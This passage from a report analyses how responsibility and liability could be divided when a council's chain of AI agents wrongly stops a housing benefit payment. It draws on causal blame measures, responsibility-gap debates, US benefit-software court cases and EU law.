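| Residence agent, income agent, official | Official |
| Income agent, official, residence agent | Official |
| Income agent, residence agent, official | Official |

The official completes the harm in four of the six orders and so gets 2/3. Each checking agent gets 1/6.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, defend this method, the Shapley value, with three conditions. The shares must add up to the group's total blame. Renaming the parties must not change their shares. If a party contributes at least as much to every possible group in one situation as in another, its share in the first must be at least as large. Only the Shapley value meets all three conditions, as an earlier theorem shows.

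The two methods give different answers because they treat substitutes differently. The degree of responsibility depends on how few changes would make a party decisive, while the Shapley value depends on how often that party is decisive across all the orders. The two agents split a small share under the Shapley value because either can replace the other, but nothing can replace the official's approval.

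This has the unwelcome result that the official's share grows as the software performs worse. If a third agent also raised a false warning, the official's Shapley value would rise from 2/3 to 3/4, and each agent's would fall to 1/12.

The shares also depend on which parties the model includes. Suppose it includes the manager, who could have required both warnings but chose a rule that either is enough. The official's share then falls to 1/2, and the manager and the two agents get 1/6 each. A council could therefore increase a junior official's share by leaving the manager out of the model. Halpern considers it an advantage that the definition leads people to argue openly about which model is right. This is an advantage, but an inquiry would have to settle that argument before the fractions would be meaningful.

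Some philosophers reject dividing responsibility at all. Friedenberg and Halpern cite David Cooper's comparison with a stew, whose flavour comes from the combination of ingredients and not from a measurable amount of each. The comparison fits the housing case quite well, since the either-warning rule, the batch of 200 and the missing journey were harmful mainly together.

### What each person knew

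Neither calculation depends on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given their beliefs before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

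Suppose the housing official believed that 2% of the letters were wrong. Approving a wrong letter carries a responsibility of 1, so the official's blame for wrongly stopping this payment is 0.02 × 1 = 0.02. If the official should have known that 40% were wrong, the blame is 0.4. The formula cannot determine which belief to use, and Chockler and Halpern point out that lawyers would argue about this.

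Friedenberg and Halpern also account for the cost of acting differently. In their version for one person, blame is how much the person could have reduced the chance of harm, multiplied by (N − extra cost)/N, where a larger N makes cost less of an excuse. Suppose a proper check would have cut the chance of this mistake by 0.9, and N is 100. The official could have made time for the check only by defying the target, at a cost of 80, while the manager could have lowered the target at a cost of 10. The official's blame is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the manager's is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. These costs are invented, and real ones would be hard to agree on, but the comparison reflects how much harder it was for the official to act differently, which the Shapley value missed.

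A causal score does not establish who had a legal duty. Two officials could have the same score even if one's job was to verify the evidence and the other's was only to correct the spelling. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that American tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs) does not necessarily reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility when another also caused the damage. Under joint and several liability, the bottle's owner could recover its full value from Suzy if Billy had no money.

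### Is there a responsibility gap?

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed. People deserve blame only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose. The operator of an ordinary machine has that control because the manual specifies what the machine will do. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is at fault. But a machine that learns during use changes its own behaviour, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict it. It also has to make mistakes to learn, so a mistake need not be a defect. Matthias gave the example of an imaginary self-adjusting lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor, and concluded that traditional ideas of responsibility could not deal with such cases.

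The argument is weaker for the housing agents. Nobody could have predicted that this particular residence check would fail, but the council could have measured how often such checks fail. A manager could use that rate to decide that claimants should have a month to reply before losing money. Matthias dismissed such statistics because they don't guarantee that a machine will work on a given occasion, but the manager's decision doesn't require a guarantee. The council also had an official available to check cases, though it allowed only 18 seconds for each. Matthias set aside human checking because one of the example machines diagnosed cancer in places with no specialist.

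Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is also more optimistic than Matthias, but because gaps may exist without being a problem. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that an unproblematic gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody.

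Königs's position is more reasonable than that comparison suggests. The claimant can recover the benefit, get an explanation and receive compensation even if nobody deserves blame. A lack of blame becomes a serious problem when officials use it to justify withholding these remedies or leaving the system unchanged.

*The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) gives the best account of the housing case. It argues that a harm caused by a machine is either blameless or the indirect fault of people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. The important question is whether those people kept the risk acceptably low. For the council, that means asking who decided that one unverified warning could stop someone's rent money.

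### When the nearest person takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish described almost the opposite danger, in which blame for a complex system's failure often falls on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control. Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame and protect the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

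The Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters over false shortfalls reported by Horizon, the accounting software they used. Blame does not always fall on a system's users, however. The Robodebt inquiry directed its strongest criticism at ministers and senior officials.

The mathematics can make the problem worse, because whoever gives final approval will pass the but-for test and receive a high Shapley value, however little time or information they had. A council should not present the official's Shapley value of 2/3 as a finding that the official was mostly to blame.

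### The 2026 impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, offer a mathematical version of the responsibility gap. Their theorem, published in April, concerns groups in which people and AI agents influence one another. They propose four conditions for dividing responsibility for an outcome:

- Attributability: only those who causally contributed can bear responsibility.
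- Foreseeability: nobody's share can exceed the probability of the outcome that they could have foreseen, given their own action.
- Non-vacuity: at least one party must bear more than a trivial share.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

According to the theorem, no division can satisfy all four if the group contains a feedback loop with at least one person and one AI agent, and the AI agents in such loops are autonomous enough. Autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1: how often an agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. This product must exceed 1 − 1/n for every AI agent in such loops, where n is the number of parties in the smallest such loop. The theorem also rests on technical assumptions, including that each agent's behaviour mixes a human-aligned part with an autonomous part, and that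 the loop settles into a single stable state.

The proof has three main steps:

1. Some outcomes depend only on the parties in the loop, so attributability excludes everyone else.
2. Each party must predict the others' partly hidden behaviour. If the lowest autonomy score is A, nobody can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − A, so nobody's share can exceed 1 − A.
3. The n shares therefore add up to at most n(1 − A). When A is above 1 − 1/n, that total is less than 1, which contradicts completeness.

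With three parties, the threshold is 2/3. If A is 0.72, each share is at most 0.28 and the total is at most 0.84, so at least 16% of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

The theorem does not apply to the housing chain, where information moves one way from the databases to the official. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that responsibility in one-way chains can be fully divided however autonomous the agents are. The theorem could become relevant if the agents adjusted their recommendations to the official's responses while still handling the same claims.

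Critics are most likely to reject the foreseeability condition, which caps an agent's share of responsibility at the probability of harm the agent foresaw. Someone who puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at another person foresees a 1/6 chance of killing them. If the victim dies, the condition assigns the shooter at most 1/6 of the responsibility. The condition can also leave responsibility unassigned when no AI is involved. For example, three managers who each foresaw a 2% risk could bear at most 6% of the responsibility between them.

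Completeness is also open to doubt, because legal shares need not add up to 1. Some accidents are nobody's fault, and joint and several liability can make each of several people liable for the whole loss.

The second step of the proof also appears to have a gap. A common outcome is easy to predict without understanding the agents. If a loop stops payments in 95% of cases, anyone who knows that figure can predict the result with a probability of about 0.95, however autonomous the agents are. An inequality in the paper's appendix includes the outcome's ordinary frequency, but the limit of 1 − A leaves it out. The paper's simulations of 3,000 invented groups cannot fill this gap, because they test whether the model follows its own formulas.

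### Making one office answerable in advance

Tibebu and Shemtaga consider naming one human overseer, but object that the overseer may have neither caused nor foreseen the harm. This is a good objection to blaming the overseer, but it matters much less if the overseer is only answerable, with a duty to explain the decision, correct it and compensate the claimant. Kiener (2022) asks whether people could bridge a responsibility gap by choosing to take responsibility. A public body doesn't have to wait for a volunteer, because the law can assign the duty to an office before anything goes wrong.

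For the housing claim, this could be the head of the benefits office. The claimant would know whom to approach and would not have to prove which agent failed. That is a large advantage because the best automated tools find the faulty step in fewer than half of cases. This arrangement would also put a senior official clearly in charge, which HMRC failed to do with its child benefit checks.

The office could work out everyone else's contribution after paying the claimant. Friedenberg and Halpern note that a defendant who has paid the full damages may try to recover part of the money from others, and that blameworthiness is likely to matter then. Causal scores would be more useful at this stage than in the claimant's appeal, because any delay or mistake in the calculation would affect organisations rather than someone waiting for rent money.

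The main objection is that the office can correct one case without fixing the underlying cause, as Human Services did when people won Robodebt appeals. Compensation may also be too small to change behaviour. If HMRC had paid its average compensation of £63 to all 14,156 claimants it suspended and later found eligible or in work, it would have spent about £0.9 million, or 1.5% of the £60 million it estimated the rollout had saved.

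The office that answers for a decision should therefore also have to find the cause of the harm by a fixed date, publish it, and contact everyone else the problem may have affected. Without the power to pause the chain and obtain other departments' records, the head of the benefits office would take the blame for failures they could not stop or investigate.

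## When do suppliers and model developers answer for the result?

If the head of the benefits office compensates the housing claimant first, the council can ask its suppliers for some of the money. Court cases about older benefit software, none of which involved AI agents, suggest that this second step is much harder than the first. Public bodies have lost to claimants, while the companies that built the software have mostly stayed out of court or settled.

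### The parties behind one decision

Five kinds of organisation could have had a part in the housing claim.

| Party | Its part in the claim | A mistake it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the language model behind the agents | Changes the model without warning its customers |
| Integrator | Combines models, tools and data into a working chain | Never tests a claim with a missing return journey |
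| Data supplier | Provides the travel records | Hides a known gap in them |
| Contractor running the service | Operates the agents from day to day | Ignores a rising number of false warnings |
| Public body | Decides the claim | Lets one unverified warning stop a payment |

One company may fill several of these roles, and the council may do the integration itself.

The council stays answerable to the claimant because the law gives it the power to decide. The claimant has no contract with the suppliers and probably doesn't know their names. The council's contract with a supplier can make the supplier pay for a mistake, but it can't relieve the council of its duty to decide lawfully.

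### Tennessee's Medicaid system

Medicaid is US public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. Tennessee's Medicaid programme, TennCare, covers about 1.7 million people. The consulting firm Deloitte designed, built and still maintains TennCare's eligibility software, TEDS, which can decide a case without human involvement.

The *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee describes how DiJuana Davis and five children lost their TennCare coverage. When TennCare moved its records into TEDS in 2019, it merged the Davis family with another family that had the same case number. Letters then went to the wrong address, and when nobody replied, TEDS ended the coverage. Davis missed an operation that TennCare had already approved.

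Several parties contributed to this error. Kimberly Hagan, a state official, had the final say on the design of TEDS. Pradhan and Liss report in *Medicaid for millions in America hinges on Deloitte-run systems plagued by errors* that Hagan pointed to a worker's typing error from 2017 and said that TennCare and Deloitte had designed the conversion rules together.

In August 2024 Judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled that TennCare had violated the constitutional right to due process, the Medicaid Act and disability law. *Case Explainer*, by Grusin and Edwards (2024), whose organisation helped bring the case, quotes the ruling that the software's mistakes were "ultimately TennCare's errors and mistakes". TennCare had also known that the software, TEDS, was wrongly ending disabled people's coverage and had taken months to fix it. The agency was therefore at fault even if Deloitte wrote the faulty code,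 and the court did not have to divide the blame between them.

Deloitte was not a defendant, although its Tennessee contract is worth $1.12 billion over a decade, according to KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan’s Disabled*. The plaintiffs wanted their coverage and better procedures, not damages. The ruling therefore did not decide whether Deloitte owes the families or the state anything. It also did not settle the remedy, and Crenshaw sent the parties to mediation. A September 2024 order from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee confirmed that the time for appeals would not start until final judgment.

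In a Florida case that has gone further, a federal judge ruled in January 2026 that the state's notices ending Medicaid coverage were unlawfully unclear and ordered the state to explain income calculations and eligibility standards better, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Medicaid Termination Notices Ruled Inadequate* (2026). An appeals court upheld the ruling on 4 November 2026, according to the National Health Law Program's *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*. Deloitte runs Florida's system too, and again was not a named defendant, as Fortune (2024) reported. The state told the court in its *Notice of Compliance* (2026) that it and Deloitte would develop new notices, so Deloitte is helping to carry out an order that binds only the state.

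Deloitte says that states own these systems and specify how they should work. Hagan's final say over TEDS supports this, but a state can own a system without understanding it. In 2010 Michigan's auditor found that Deloitte had not passed on the skills the state needed to run its benefits system, Bridges, independently. The original contract of about $70 million grew by $50 million. Michigan says it can now run Bridges by itself. A council that couldn't run its system without its supplier would struggle to check the supplier's work, or to prove in a dispute that the work was poor.

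### Michigan's fraud-detection system

Michigan's MiDAS led to lawsuits against the state and its contractors. The software could find someone guilty of fraud for not returning a questionnaire or for choosing certain multiple-choice answers, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

The state later reviewed 62,784 of the system's fraud findings. About 85% of the 40,195 findings that the software made alone were wrong, as were 44% of the 22,589 in which staff took some part. Staff involvement clearly did not make the findings reliable. The gap between the two error rates does not measure exactly how much the staff helped, because the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases.

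#### The state's liability

Grant Bauserman received unemployment benefits in 2013 and 2014. In December 2014 the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. He appealed on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. In September 2015 it accepted that he had been eligible, and it later returned the money.

In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Bauserman and others sued for damages. Four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices allowed the suit to proceed, holding that the state could be liable whether or not the people acting for it were following official policy. The main exception applies when another branch of government already provides an adequate remedy. Two of the three dissenting justices argued that only the legislature could create such a claim.

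The parties announced the $20 million settlement that October, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). When announcing the settlement, the Attorney General explained that an earlier ruling had limited the class to people from whom the agency first took money on or after 9 March 2015. A filing deadline excluded anyone who had lost money earlier.

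#### The contractors' liability

In *Cahoo*, a separate case that began in 2017, claimants sued agency staff and three contractors. By 2022, the remaining contractors were FAST Enterprises, which supplied and configured the software, and CSG Government Solutions, which helped manage the project. Both argued that, as private companies, they could not be liable for violating constitutional rights.

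In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* (2022), Judge David Lawson concluded that the contractors were so "entwined" with the state that claimants could sue them as state actors. The contractors' employees worked alongside state staff, used state email addresses and answered to a state manager.

FAST also denied causing the harm. The agency had decided to treat silence as fraud before it hired FAST, and the remaining plaintiffs said they had never seen the faulty notices. Lawson thought a trial should settle the matter. FAST had helped put the policy into operation and maintained the system under a warranty, and account records showed frequent logins around the time of the notices. Witnesses disagreed about whether FAST's staff had helped write them.

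The trial never took place. In June 2023 an appeals court ruled for the agency's supervisors because the plaintiffs had not shown that they violated clearly established law. *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* (Muyskens, 2024) reported that the contractors settled in January 2024. *Cahoo* shows that a contractor can face such a claim, but the case ended without a final finding that one was liable. Lawson had refused to let the case proceed as a class action, which greatly reduced what the contractors stood to lose.

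Lawson's reasoning would apply more easily to an integrator with staff in the council's offices than to a model developer that sells the same service to thousands of customers. Working for the government, even full-time, is not enough to make a company a state actor. A developer could therefore escape this kind of claim even if a change to its model had caused the false warnings.

Courts might also hold a supplier liable as its customer's agent. In the private-sector case *Mobley v. Workday*, a rejected job applicant sued a company whose software screens candidates for employers. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the claim to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent because they had delegated part of the hiring decision to it. In 2025 the judge let other older applicants join an age discrimination claim. Both were preliminary rulings under employment law, so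 they would not automatically apply to a company that screens benefit claims.

### Recovering the cost by contract

A public body that has compensated claimants can try to recover the money from a supplier that broke a warranty (a promise about how the product will perform) or agreed to an indemnity (a promise to cover certain losses). Indiana's dispute with IBM shows how slow this can be. The state hired IBM in 2006 to modernise its welfare system under a $1.3 billion contract, which it cancelled in 2009 after complaints about delays and errors. In 2017 a judge ordered IBM to pay a net $78 million to the state, not to the people whose benefits had been late. Appeals continued until 2019.

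Contracts also often cap what a supplier must pay. Suppose an integrator earns £100,000 a year from the council and caps its liability at that amount. If its faulty chain wrongly stops 1,000 payments and each costs £500 to put right, the council loses £500,000 and can recover only a fifth of it.

The council also needs the supplier's help while the dispute continues. Liss and Pradhan (2024), in *Errors in Deloitte-Run Medicaid Systems Can Cost Millions*, reported that people risked losing healthcare and food aid while states waited for Deloitte to make repairs. The contract should require the supplier to fix urgent faults before the parties settle who pays. It should also guarantee the council access to logs, because the council cannot prove a breach with evidence that only the supplier holds.

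### Providers and deployers under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties before any harm occurs. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. If the council bought a finished chain, the integrator would normally be the provider and the council would be the deployer.

For a high-risk system, the provider must manage risks, test accuracy, make logging and human oversight possible, and prepare technical documentation. It must also monitor the system after launch. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor its operation, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. A public body must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first using most such systems.

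A deployer can become the provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying one, or giving another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. If the council used a general office assistant to assess eligibility for housing benefit, it would become the provider of a high-risk system. Turning on an option that the original provider had planned for and tested would not normally have this effect. The either-warning rule could therefore make the council the provider if the integrator had not offered it as a setting.

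When the council becomes the provider, the original provider must still supply information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out turning its product into a high-risk system. Companies that supply components for high-risk systems must generally agree in writing what help they will give. Developers of general-purpose models must also give documentation to companies that build on those models.

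Because of the 2026 postponement, these duties start in December 2027 for new benefit systems and as late as August 2030 for older ones that public authorities use. The Act creates no general right to compensation, but a breach could help a claimant prove fault under national law. Regulators can fine companies, and each country decides to what extent regulators can fine public bodies.

### Would product liability cover a stopped benefit?

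The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) notes that the directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

The Directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. It does not cover purely financial loss. If the housing claimant lost €2,100 in benefit and paid €150 in late fees, neither sum would be recoverable. If the stress also caused a diagnosed depression and the claimant lost €4,000 in wages while ill, the illness and the wages might qualify, but the original €2,250 still would not. The claimant would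 also have to convince a court that software for assessing benefits was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety people are entitled to expect.

The rules on evidence are more generous to claimants. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can rebut these presumptions, but they would still be very useful to the housing claimant for the kinds of damage that the Directive covers.

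A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped people recover financial losses that national law already recognised. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it withdrew it that October.

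The GDPR fits the stopped benefit better. It requires organisations to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate, and a false report that the claimant is abroad is inaccurate personal data. People can claim compensation for financial and non-financial damage caused by a breach. If several organisations are responsible for the same damage, the claimant can recover the full amount from any of them. But an inaccurate record does not by itself prove a breach, so the council could defend itself by showing that its checks were reasonable.

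### When every agent works as specified

Suppose one company's residence-checking agent returns "unconfirmed" whenever it finds no return journey, and another company's orchestrating agent treats every answer except "confirmed" as a warning. Both agents work as documented and pass their own tests, but together they turn every missing return journey into a reason to stop a payment.

Neither supplier has broken a promise to follow its specification, so the council can recover its costs only if someone promised that the whole chain would work. Under the AI Act, whoever assembled the chain for benefit decisions would normally be its provider and would have to test it as a whole. If the council assembled it, there would be no separate integrator to blame. Under the Product Liability Directive, a court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products used alongside the supplier's. A supplier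 therefore could not defend itself with its manual alone, but the Directive still would not cover the lost benefit.

US law has similar gaps. Srinivasan points out that rules on defective components assume a manufacturer chose the parts in advance, not that an agent picked them as it worked. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars developers and users from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not settle which of several companies should pay.

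A public body can avoid this problem more easily than Srinivasan's argument suggests. The council can restrict its orchestrating agent to an approved list of suppliers, so that people have chosen every possible combination and can test them. It does not need to risk letting the agent pick unknown suppliers during a benefit claim.

#### Three ways to share liability

Srinivasan suggests three possible rules for harm that several companies' agents cause together. Suppose that harm costs €90,000.

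Under joint and several liability, the injured person could recover the full €90,000 from any one of the companies, even if another had gone bankrupt. The objection is that a small supplier could have to pay for a larger company's mistake, and might stop bidding for public contracts because it could not get insurance.

Under proportional liability, each company would pay according to its fault. If a court assigned half the fault to a bankrupt company, €45,000 would remain unpaid. The court would also need to know how much each agent contributed. Automated tools often identify the wrong agent, and even identifying the right one does not establish its percentage share.

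The third rule would presume that the orchestrating agent's developer was mainly responsible unless it proved otherwise. This would give the injured person an obvious company to pursue, and that company may be able to record the handovers. But the developer may not have chosen the other agents or the council's rules. The developer might also respond by refusing to work with competitors' agents, which would leave the council more dependent on one supplier.

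For public decisions, the claimant should be able to recover everything from the council. The presumption should then fall on the integrator, because it is better placed than the orchestrating agent's developer to test how the parts work together. The integrator could rebut the presumption by showing, for example, that the council had ignored a warning about the either-warning rule. If the council was its own integrator, it would bear the cost unless it proved that a supplier was at fault.

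Artzt and deVadoss argue in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that organisations should explicitly allocate responsibility in advance, and that legal duties should follow from the choice to let an agent act without human review. Jenkins and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of 30 experts in March 2026, add that the allocation should identify who controls each decision and resource, who holds the evidence, and when duties to monitor or compensate pass to someone else.

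Contracts could do much of this without new legislation, but a small council has little power to negotiate with a large model developer and may have to accept its standard terms. An integrator that takes responsibility for the whole chain would face the same terms and charge the council for the risk. The council should include that charge when it compares the cost of agents with that of employing more caseworkers.
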